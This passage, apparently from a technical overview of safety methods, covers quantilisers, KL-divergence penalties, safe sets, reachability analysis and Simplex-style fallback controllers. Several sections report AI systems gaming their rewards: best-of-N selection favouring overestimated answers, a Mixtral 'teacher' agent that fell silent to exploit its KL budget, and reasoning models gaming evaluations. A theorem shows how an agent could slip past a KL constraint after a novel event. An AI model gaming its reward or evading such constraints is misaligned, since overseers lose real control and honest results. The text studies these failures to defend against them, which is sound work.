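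A quantiliser starts from a base distribution $P$, such as the flight plans that human pilots choose. It ranks the plans by estimated value, keeps the best fraction $q$ and samples from those in proportion to $P$. A plan $a$ in the top fraction gets probability $P(a)/q$, and the others get zero. (*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact formula that also covers ties at the cut-off.)

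A quantiliser makes no plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $P$. If pilots choose a disastrous plan once in a million flights, a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ chooses one at most once in 100,000 flights, however wrong its value estimates are. This bound is useful only if $P$ is already very safe. It also weakens quickly if the agent quantilises each step separately, because the factors multiply. After six choices with $q=0.1$, a disastrous sequence could be up to a million times as likely as it was under $P$.

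*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two further objections to quantilisers. Lowering $q$ seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to build successors that quantilise.

Developers of language models use a closely related method called best-of-$N$, which draws $N$ answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the original model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the true quality of the chosen answers eventually fell as $N$ grew. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that control robots from images and instructions, where the method increasingly picked actions with overestimated scores as $N$ grew.

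That paper also tried spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates, with $N$ fixed at 75. Some settings raised the rate of safe task completion by 8 to 9 percentage points from the unsteered model's 43.8%, but spreading the choice very evenly lost most of the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers unlike those the model usually gives.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents limited optimisation as a complement to better oversight. The intuition is that an agent has to search harder to game its reward than to find the behaviour its designers want. That may often be true, but some undesirable strategies are very simple.

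### Penalties on divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one policy $\pi$ departs from a reference policy $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}.$$

With the natural logarithm, the divergence is measured in nats. It measures how strongly, on average, an action taken by $\pi$ indicates that it came from $\pi$ rather than from the reference $\rho$. An agent that always takes an action to which the reference gives 1% probability has a divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ is equally far from its base distribution. If the reference gives the action zero probability, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit on the divergence rules the action out. This makes the divergence attractive for safety, as long as the reference is the trusted person's actual behaviour.

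The reference is usually a model that imitates the person. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) says that developers trained all the leading language models of the time with reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers and penalised divergence from a base model, which had learned to predict human text.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule it out. The agent copies the imitator exactly and takes the action 1% of the time. The three divergences are:

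- from the agent to the imitator, 0;
- from the person to the imitator, $\ln(1/0.99) \approx 0.01$ nats;
- from the agent to the person, infinite.

Training an imitator makes its divergence from the demonstrator small, and a KL penalty limits the learner's divergence from the imitator. But neither limits the learner's divergence from the demonstrator, which is what matters for safety.

The agent can also repeat an unusual action with little additional penalty. If the imitator gave the action a 1% probability every time, a hundred repetitions would add 460 nats to the penalty. But an imitator that predicts the next action from everything so far will adjust after seeing the action once. If it then gives the action a 99% probability, the first use adds 4.6 nats and the other ninety-nine add about 1 nat in total.

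### The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator has this weakness whenever something new happens. Their imitator assigns a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$ to every computable way the person might act, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program that describes it, and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $x$.

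Let $U$ be the agent's utility function (for example, its total reward), and let $E$ be an event that a program can recognise and that has just happened for the first time. Choose any target $v$ below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve from this point. The theorem says that some policy exceeds $v$ while its total divergence from the imitator, over all its remaining actions, is at most

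$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d \ \text{ bits}.$$

Here $\xi(h)$ is the probability the ideal predictor assigned to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant independent of the event and the time. A bit is about 0.69 nats. The proof follows.

1. Take any program $\nu$ that might describe the person. Construct a twin, $\nu'$, that acts like $\nu$ until $E$ happens and then switches to a policy $\pi^*$ that exceeds $v$.
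2. The twin needs extra code to recognise $E$, compute $U$ and search for $\pi^*$. The search takes $v\,\xi(h)$ as an input, which explains the third term. Altogether the twin is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than $\nu$, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as large.
3. Until $E$ happens, $\nu$ and $\nu'$ make identical predictions. No amount of earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.
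4. Summed over all the programs, the twins therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight when $E$ happens. The imitator gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi^*$ gives it.
5. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is therefore at most $\Delta$ bits, and so is its average, the divergence.

Before the event, the agent could copy the imitator with zero divergence. If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, it could then switch to near-optimal behaviour for the rest of its life, and its total divergence from the imitator would be about 13.9 nats.

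More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Some events are new by definition, such as the clock reaching step $T$. A short program can recognise this event when $T$ is a round number, even an enormous one.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that it is harmful. To argue for harm, Cohen and colleagues rely on a separate premise, that an agent with an imperfect reward can get close to the maximum only by doing things its designers would reject, such as seizing control of the reward. The size of $\Delta$ also matters. A program that sums an agent's rewards is very short, but a learned reward model with billions of parameters may have no short description, in which case the bound could be far larger than any limit a developer would set.

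Changing the distance measure does not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues also examine total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event. A limit of 0.01 on this measure lets an agent take a forbidden action 1% of the time, even if the imitator is perfect.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. A separate model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the design of the network capped the total divergence per episode at either 10 or 20 nats.

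With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply scored 0.5 because it counted as neutral. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of it. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With a budget of 10 nats, it also shifted towards silence but could not make every reply empty.

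GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the unmodified model over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. The researchers also doubled the episode length while keeping the same total budget, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The researchers conclude that developers should think in terms of total divergence instead of divergence per token.

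A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher would stay silent like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from the imitator. This seems likely, but they did not measure it. The evidence comes from six agents trained on one task, and the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

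### Real networks and mild failures

One objection is that trained networks are not ideal Bayesian predictors. An ideal imitator becomes less certain in unfamiliar states, but some trained networks become more certain. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts at simulated robotic tasks. The networks' predicted spread of actions shrank almost to zero away from the demonstrations.

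An overconfident imitator avoids the loophole in the theorem but causes a different problem. For policies with normally distributed actions, the divergence includes the squared distance between the agent's and the imitator's average actions, divided by twice the imitator's variance. If the averages differ by 1 and the imitator's standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01, this term rises from 50 nats to 5,000. The penalty then keeps the agent close to the imitator's guess where the least data supports it. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with an imitator whose uncertainty grows away from the data. Their agents learned better, but a reward-maximising agent can exploit that uncertainty.

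Language models are probably closer to the Bayesian case, because they give every possible token some probability and adjust to the text so far. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats this adjustment as approximate Bayesian prediction. But it assumes that some model in the class can approximate the ideal predictor, so it can't show how closely trained models approximate it. The Mixtral experiment is more direct evidence that a simple, unlikely behaviour can continue with little penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it did not test whether near-optimal policies are simple in general.

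The failure was also mild, since a silent teacher is unhelpful but harmless. The agent was weak and could not have done serious damage, so the experiment provides little evidence of how bad such a failure could be. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives more recent evidence that reinforcement learning encourages models to game their evaluations. In four pairs of open models, training for reasoning raised the rate of such behaviour by 32% to 170%. The general problem therefore persists in newer models, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of a KL penalty.

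In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter suggested applying the penalty to summaries of a text as well as to its individual tokens. A conversation full of silence might look normal token by token but very odd in summary. The commenter noted that this would need testing.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with one from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps every model of the person that has a non-negligible weight. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and with the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

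Suppose the imitator has two plausible models of a pilot. One assigns a 70% probability to flying north and 30% to flying east, and the other assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each direction, so it flies north 60% of the time, flies east 30% of the time and asks the pilot the remaining 10%. If the models disagree completely, it always asks.

As long as the models the imitator keeps include the true model of the person, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. The agent's divergence from the person is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, so the agent cannot take that action under any finite divergence limit.

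The 2021 paper tested the imitator on a toy problem in which it chose restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the human travel agent. Over 20 runs, no client left, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. That was about 4% of the recommendations, since most steps didn't require one. The proof also shows that the probability of asking shrinks over time, but its bound is far too loose to predict a figure like 487.

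The guarantee requires the true model of the person to be one of the candidates, which is unrealistic for a real human. No one knows how to compute a good approximation for a large language model, either. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the candidates, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

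### Agents that assume the worst

Pessimism can also apply to the agent's models of the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its models by probability, keeps the most probable ones until they cover a share $\beta$ of its total belief, and picks the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. It hands a decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

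The safety proof uses the same kind of twin as the theorem on unprecedented events, but here the twin protects people. For any event $E$ that has never happened, one possible model of the world, $\mu_E$, matches the true world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Past experience cannot refute it. If the agent keeps this model, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

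$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the starting weight of the twin. The designer does not need to describe $E$ or even think of it. But if the twin's weight is one in a million, keeping the bound to 1% requires the agent to cover all but a hundred-millionth of its belief.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) offers a simpler version. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible to receive a reward of $-L$. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, trying anything new risks a large loss for little gain. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value falls to $-1$ or below, and also at random times that become rarer. This override is much like a monitor with a fallback controller.

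They prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor or better at almost all times. They also prove that it never causes $E$ before a mentor does if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the required $L$. The bound on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to $L$. With $L$ at a million, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a starting weight of $e^{-10}$ on the true world, it allows up to a billion such steps on average. The real number could be much smaller, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether the trade-off is acceptable.

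Their agent is not computable, and it avoids beneficial new events along with harmful ones. It might also build a successor without its constraints, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

Both guarantees cover only events that the agent causes before a mentor does, so they depend on the mentor never causing a disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the results of others' earlier actions. A pilot who would never crash a drone on their own flight may be unable to avoid a crash if they take control when the drone is two metres from a wall and flying at full speed.

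## States from which failure can still be avoided

A safety layer has to intervene before failure becomes unavoidable, so it needs a way to determine where that point lies. In some states that are not themselves failures, failure is already unavoidable, while in the rest the right actions can still prevent it forever. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a car driving straight at a wall.

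### The car and the wall

Suppose the car is $d$ metres from the wall, approaches it at $v$ metres per second, and can brake at up to 1 m/s². The failure states are those with $d < 0$, so a car that stops with its bumper just touching the wall has not failed. Full braking takes $v$ seconds to stop the car. Its average speed during that time is $v/2$, so it travels $v^2/2$ metres. The car can avoid the wall exactly when

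$$\frac{v^2}{2} \le d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v \le \sqrt{2d}.$$

At 8 m from the wall, the car's highest safe speed is 4 m/s. At 5 m/s it needs at least 12.5 m to stop, so even if it brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall two seconds later at 3 m/s.

With maximum braking $b$ and a distance $d$ in which to stop, the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2bd}$. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) draw the same boundary in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* for a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s². With 8 m in which to stop, that vehicle could be travelling at up to about 8.9 m/s.

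### Invariance and the largest safe set

The exact definition of a safe set uses two kinds of invariance. A set of states $\Omega$ is forward invariant under a given controller if the system never leaves it once inside:

$$s_0 \in \Omega \;\Rightarrow\; s_t \in \Omega \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0.$$

A set of states is control invariant if some controller that respects the machine's physical limits makes it forward invariant. A safe set is a control-invariant set that contains no failure states.

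The set of all states with $d \ge 0$ contains no failure states, but it is not a safe set, because a car 8 m from the wall and approaching it at 5 m/s will leave the set whatever the driver does. The set of states in which the car is parked in front of the wall is safe, since a parked car can stay where it is. The set of all states with $v \le \sqrt{2d}$, together with those in which the car is standing still or moving away from the wall, is also safe.

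The margin, $d - v^2/2$, is the distance that would remain after full braking. While the car brakes at 1 m/s², its distance to the wall and its stopping distance both fall by $v$ metres per second, so the margin stays constant until the car stops. If the car coasts, its distance to the wall falls but its stopping distance doesn't, so the margin shrinks by $v$ metres per second. The set is therefore forward invariant under full braking but not under coasting.

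Nagumo's theorem generalises this kind of check. Suppose a smooth function $h$ is zero on the boundary of a set and positive inside it. Under mild conditions, the set is forward invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at any point on the boundary as the system moves. The designer can therefore check the boundary instead of following every possible trajectory through the set.

The largest safe set is called the viability kernel, written $\Omega^*$. It exists because the union of two safe sets is also a safe set. From any state in the union, the system can follow the controller of whichever original set contains that state. For the car, the kernel contains every state with $d \ge 0$ in which the margin is non-negative or the car is not approaching the wall.

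When the outcome of an action is uncertain, Oh and colleagues use the strict definition and count the action as safe only if every possible next state, however unlikely, lies in $\Omega^*$. If a wet road could reduce the car's braking to 0.8 m/s², the highest safe speed at 8 m would fall from 4 to about 3.6 m/s.

### Deriving a formula in advance

For the car, the monitor can calculate $d - v^2/2$ and check its sign. Hobbs and colleagues call a safe set explicit when a formula like this describes it. The check takes almost no computing time, but few machines have such a simple formula.

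One way to find a formula is to look for a quantity that behaves like energy and falls whenever a particular controller is running. If the quantity starts below some level, it stays below it, so the states below that level form a forward-invariant set. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a system equivalent to a car that must stay within 1 m of a central point and never exceed 1 m/s in either direction. Its controller pulls it towards the centre like a damped spring. With $x$ as the position, the formula is

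$$1.2x^2 + 0.2xv + 1.1v^2 \le 1.$$

The result is an ellipse that covers about 75% of the viability kernel. The monitor would treat the other quarter as unsafe, although the car could avoid failure from there. For more complicated machines, the excluded share can be much larger, and the search for a formula may fail.

### Simulating the fallback controller

A monitor can also test one state at a time, without a description of the whole safe set. It simulates the fallback controller from that state for $T$ seconds and checks two things: that the simulated path never enters a failure state, and that it ends in a small set already known to be safe, such as the set of parked cars. If $\phi(t;s)$ is the state that the fallback controller reaches from $s$ after $t$ seconds, and $\Omega_0$ is the known resting set, the states that pass are

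$$\Omega = \{\, s : \phi(t;s) \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T, \text{ and } \phi(T;s) \in \Omega_0 \,\}.$$

Hobbs and colleagues call this an implicit safe set because it is defined by the simulation, without an explicit boundary. The fallback controller must also keep the system inside $\Omega_0$ once it arrives, so that a finite simulation can establish safety for all time.

The monitor tests a proposed action by simulating it and then the fallback. Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall at 3 m/s, and the learned policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² for one second. That would leave the car 6.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, with a stopping distance of 8 m, so the monitor rejects the action. Coasting for one second would leave 7 m and a stopping distance of 4.5 m, so the monitor allows it.

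A resting set is easy to find for a car, which can park, or a drone, which can hover. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, but it can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can wait in a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a tiny disturbance can push a system out of such a thin resting set. In practice the designer needs a controller that brings the system back, or a somewhat larger resting set around the original one.

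The simulation must also be long enough for the car to stop. From 4 m/s the car takes four seconds to stop, so a three-second simulation would end with the car still moving, and the monitor would reject a safe state. A longer simulation accepts more states, but its predictions become less accurate. The simulation also checks only a finite number of moments. A drone flying at 10 m/s moves a metre between checks a tenth of a second apart, so the simulation could miss a collision with a thin cable. Smaller time steps or a wider safety margin reduce this problem.

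A poor choice of fallback controller can rule out many good states. In another of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, a vehicle moves at constant speed and its fallback is always to turn left in a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1 m and the vehicle is driving parallel to a wall on its left, the fallback needs 2 m of space. It needs 1 m even when the vehicle is driving directly away from the wall, because the circle brings it back. In both cases the vehicle could avoid the wall by driving straight on for a while, but the monitor only checks the fallback.

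*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without a resting set. Its planner for a small racing car checks possible manoeuvres against every disturbance within set limits, but only over a short period. In 540 simulated runs, the car crashed 26 times, compared with 141 for a similar planner that ignored disturbances. In 25 of those 26 crashes, the car started so close to the edge of the track that it probably couldn't have been saved. The researchers suspect that the remaining crash happened because the planner accepted a manoeuvre that was safe for the period it checked but made a crash unavoidable afterwards.

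### Working backwards on a grid

The viability kernel can also be computed by starting from the failure states and working backwards. On a finite graph, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the following algorithm:

1. Mark every failure state as dangerous.
2. Find each unmarked state in which every action could lead to a marked state, and mark it too.
3. Repeat the second step until a round adds nothing.

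The unmarked states are the viability kernel. The final marking is called a fixed point, because applying the rule again does not change it.

In a simplified example, a car's distance from the wall is a whole number from 0 to 6 m and its speed is a whole number from 0 to 3 m/s. Each second, the car travels at its current speed, then brakes by 1 m/s, keeps its speed or accelerates by 1 m/s, up to the maximum. Moving past the wall is a failure. The table gives the round in which the algorithm marks each state.

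| Speed | 0 m | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m | 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | safe |
| 2 m/s | 1 | 1 | 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 m/s | 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 0 m/s | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

In the first round, the algorithm marks the six states in which the car will pass the wall within a second. The second round adds three more. For example, a car at 2 m and 2 m/s reaches the wall at 1 m/s or faster, and the first round already marked all such states. The third round adds the car at 5 m and 3 m/s, since even braking takes it to 2 m and 2 m/s. The fourth round adds nothing, leaving 18 of the 28 states safe. The round in which a state is marked is also the longest time, in seconds, that the car can delay the crash from that state.

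This grid is stricter than the formula. At 3 m/s it requires 6 m of space instead of 4.5 m, because the simplified car travels for a second before braking has any effect.

The second step uses "could lead" because the result of an action may also depend on the environment, as when wind pushes a drone off course. The algorithm always assumes the worst possible result. If the car's brakes could fail in any second, it would assume that they failed every time. It would then mark all 21 states in which the car is moving, and only the states in which the car is parked would be safe. The overview article acknowledges that treating unlikely and likely events alike can be too conservative.

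The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, but a fine grid for a real machine can have an enormous number of states.

### The Hamilton–Jacobi value function

In continuous space, a value function $V$ replaces the marks. $V(s)$ is the smallest safety margin the system will ever have, starting from state $s$, if the controller acts as well as possible against the worst possible disturbance. A state is safe exactly when $V(s) \ge 0$.

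The calculation uses the margin function $g$, which is negative on the failure states and nowhere else. If $f(s,a,w)$ is the next state after action $a$ and disturbance $w$, the value over $H$ steps comes from starting with $V_H(s) = g(s)$ and working backwards:

$$V_k(s) = \min\Big\{ g(s),\; \max_a \min_w V_{k+1}\big(f(s,a,w)\big) \Big\}.$$

The outer minimum records the worst moment so far. The maximum and minimum inside it correspond to the algorithm's second step, where the controller chooses an action and the environment responds. As the horizon grows, the values converge, and the states with non-negative values form the viability kernel. Taking the maximising action in each state gives a fallback controller.

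For the car, $g$ is the distance to the wall. While the car is approaching, the final value is $d - v^2/2$, the same margin as before. At 8 m and 5 m/s that is $-4.5$, so the car is 4.5 m short of the space it needs to stop. With a one-second horizon, the value would be $+3.5$, because the car cannot reach the wall in that time. A horizon that is too short can therefore make a state look safe even when a crash is unavoidable.

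In continuous time, a partial differential equation replaces the step-by-step formula, and the method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability after this equation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game in which the disturbance can respond instantly to the controller. Real wind doesn't respond to the controller, but assuming that it can makes the guarantee cover the worst possible wind.

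The backward reachable tube is the set of lost states, those from which the disturbance can force a failure at some time within the horizon. A backward reachable set covers only failure at the end of the horizon, so it can leave out a state from which a simulated drone flies through the corner of a building but is back in clear air by the end.

### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

The value function can rarely be written as a formula, so a computer usually calculates it at the points of a grid. With 100 points for each variable, the car's distance and speed need 10,000 points. A drone's position and velocity have three components each, so these six variables need $10^{12}$ points. Storing a four-byte number for each point would take 4 terabytes. Adding the drone's tilt and rotation makes twelve variables, which need $10^{24}$ points.

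Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for grid-based computation at six continuous variables, while *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts it at five. The limit depends on how fine a grid the designer needs and how long the computation can be allowed to run. Gould and colleagues report that the computation took over 38 hours for a three-variable model of a racing car. A six-variable model took over 115 hours even on a coarser grid, and the car still crashed because the values between grid points were too inaccurate.

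For small models, software is now fast enough to recompute the safe set while a robot is moving, for example when the wind changes. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solved a standard three-variable problem in about 9 milliseconds on a graphics processor, with 51 points per variable. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable but 0.22 seconds with 51. At the same speed per point, a six-variable problem with 51 points per variable would take about ten minutes, and a single copy of the values would need about 70 gigabytes, over three times the processor's memory. Weekly and Bayen say their method does not change the exponential growth.

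Some models can be split into smaller ones. If a ten-variable model splits into parts with four, four and two variables, a grid with 100 points per variable shrinks from $10^{20}$ points to about 200 million. Bansal and colleagues report results of this kind for a ten-variable model of a drone near hover. The split is exact for some systems and gives a somewhat smaller safe set for others. For many systems, no useful split is known. Neural networks can approximate the value function in higher dimensions, but their errors weaken the guarantee.

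### The cost of a smaller safe set

A designer who can't compute the viability kernel can use any smaller safe set. The guarantee is just as strong, but the learned policy has less freedom and the safety layer intervenes more often.

Suppose the car can brake at 1 m/s², but its fallback controller uses only half of that. With 8 m left, the monitor's speed limit falls from 4 to about 2.8 m/s. If the car drives those 8 m as fast as the monitor permits, it takes about 5.7 seconds instead of 4. The slower approach may be acceptable if it allows a gentler stop or a simpler proof.

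A small safe set can also prevent the machine from doing its job at all. A drone may have to cross a gusty gap to reach a customer. If the safe set excludes the gap, the drone can't make the delivery, even if it could cross safely. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that ended up taking the exit because they could not find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

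## Switching to a trusted controller or correcting the action

When a monitor rejects an action, the safety layer has to send the machine a different one. It can switch to the fallback controller, or it can change the learned policy's proposed action by the smallest amount that makes it safe. Both methods can keep the machine inside a safe set, but they differ in how much freedom they leave the policy and in what engineers have to verify.

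### One state under both methods

Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall and approaching it at 4 m/s. The safety layer decides every 0.5 seconds, and the car can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². The policy proposes full acceleration, $u=+1$.

If the car holds an acceleration $u$ for half a second, its new distance and speed are

$$d' = 10 - 4(0.5) - \tfrac{1}{2}u(0.5)^2 = 8 - 0.125u, \qquad v' = 4 + 0.5u.$$

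With $u=+1$, the car would be 7.875 m from the wall, moving at 4.5 m/s. It would then need $4.5^2/2 = 10.125$ m to stop, so the monitor rejects the action.

A switching layer instead applies full braking, $u=-1$. Half a second later the car is 8.125 m from the wall at 3.5 m/s and needs 6.125 m to stop.

A correcting layer finds the acceptable action closest to $+1$. The margin after half a second is the new distance minus the new stopping distance:

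$$d' - \frac{v'^2}{2} = (8 - 0.125u) - (8 + 2u + 0.125u^2) = -0.125\,u\,(u+17).$$

This is non-negative only when $u$ lies between $-17$ and 0. The car's limits narrow the range to between $-1$ and 0, so the smallest correction is to set $u = 0$. The car coasts to 8 m at 4 m/s, where it needs exactly 8 m to stop.

The correction interferes less at first but uses up the whole margin. At the next decision, the same calculation gives $-0.125(u+1)(u+16)$, and only full braking keeps this from being negative. The car must brake as hard as it can until it stops with its bumper touching the wall, whereas under the switching layer it still has 2 m to spare. If the brakes were slightly weaker than assumed, the corrected car would crash, so a designer would normally add a buffer. If the monitor requires a margin of 1 m after each step, the smallest correction sets $u$ to about $-0.48$ instead of 0.

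### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the best-known switching design, the Simplex architecture. According to Crenshaw (2008), Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a system that switches between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one. Aerospace engineers call this and related designs "run-time assurance".

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a faster one. They can still use the fast program if a small, verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items and then checks that the output is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct,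 even if the fast program has errors.

There may be no way to tell whether a command to a machine is the right one, so Sha's solution is to check only the state that the command would lead to. The system rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and accepts all others. The architecture has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has verified (here the learned policy), a high-assurance controller that is simple enough to verify (the fallback controller), and a decision module (the monitor and the switch).

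Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

### The switching test and its margin

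*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls an action recoverable if the fallback controller can still guarantee safety one time step later. The monitor can test this in three ways. If the machine is predictable, the monitor can simulate one step. If the outcome is uncertain, it can calculate every state the machine might reach and reject the action if any of them is outside the recoverable region, where the fallback controller can guarantee safety. It can also switch without checking the proposed action, whenever the distance to the edge of that region is smaller than the largest change any action could cause in one step.

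A monitor that ignores the proposed action is simple but needs a large margin. In each step, the car's margin shrinks by $(1+u)$ times the distance it travels. Half a second of full acceleration from 4 m/s covers 2.125 m, so it uses 4.25 m of margin. Since the car needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s, the monitor would have to switch at that speed whenever the car was less than 12.25 m from the wall, even if the policy proposed braking.

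Whether the monitor accepts an action also depends on the time between decisions. If it decided every 0.1 seconds, one step of full acceleration would use only 0.81 m of the 2 m available at the 10 m state, so the monitor would accept the action that it rejects when decisions are half a second apart.

### Returning control to the policy

According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback controller in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is safe, but if the controller can only brake, a delivery robot will never finish its delivery after the switch.

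Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of returning control. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the monitor no longer detects a problem. A latched system waits for a separate condition, such as a fixed delay or permission from a human operator.

An unlatched system may switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback controller. Suppose the policy keeps proposing full acceleration from the 10 m state. The fallback controller brakes for 2.5 seconds, until the car is 3.125 m from the wall at 1.5 m/s. The monitor then accepts half a second of acceleration, which takes the car to 2.25 m at 2 m/s, and the fallback controller has to brake for another two seconds. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this switching, known as chatter, can wear out actuators and be unpleasant for passengers.

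One remedy is a minimum period under the fallback controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) do this with a delivery robot to give the fallback controller time to stabilise the robot before the learned policy takes over again.

Phan and colleagues propose two other rules. The monitor can wait to return control until the machine is well inside the region where the policy's actions pass the test, or it can simulate the policy for several steps and return control only if every simulated action passes. In the car example, a two-step simulation would show that the second acceleration fails the test, so the fallback controller would keep braking. The choice of rule affects performance but not safety, as long as the monitor never returns control in a state where the policy's action fails the test.

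The Neural Simplex Architecture also retrains the policy while the fallback controller is in control. The policy continues to propose actions, but the system only simulates them. It gives unrecoverable actions a large negative reward and updates the policy with the results, so the policy is less likely to repeat the mistake when it regains control. Phan and colleagues applied their design to a rover crossing an obstacle field and to an artificial pancreas.

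### Auto GCAS

F-16 fighter aircraft already use a switching system, with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously compares the aircraft's predicted flight path with a profile of the ground below. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the autopilot takes over when the predicted path touches the profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the terrain.

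On 5 May 2016, a trainee pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor repeatedly radioed the trainee to recover. Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The trainee told Thuloweit that he woke up and started to pull up, but the system had already activated.

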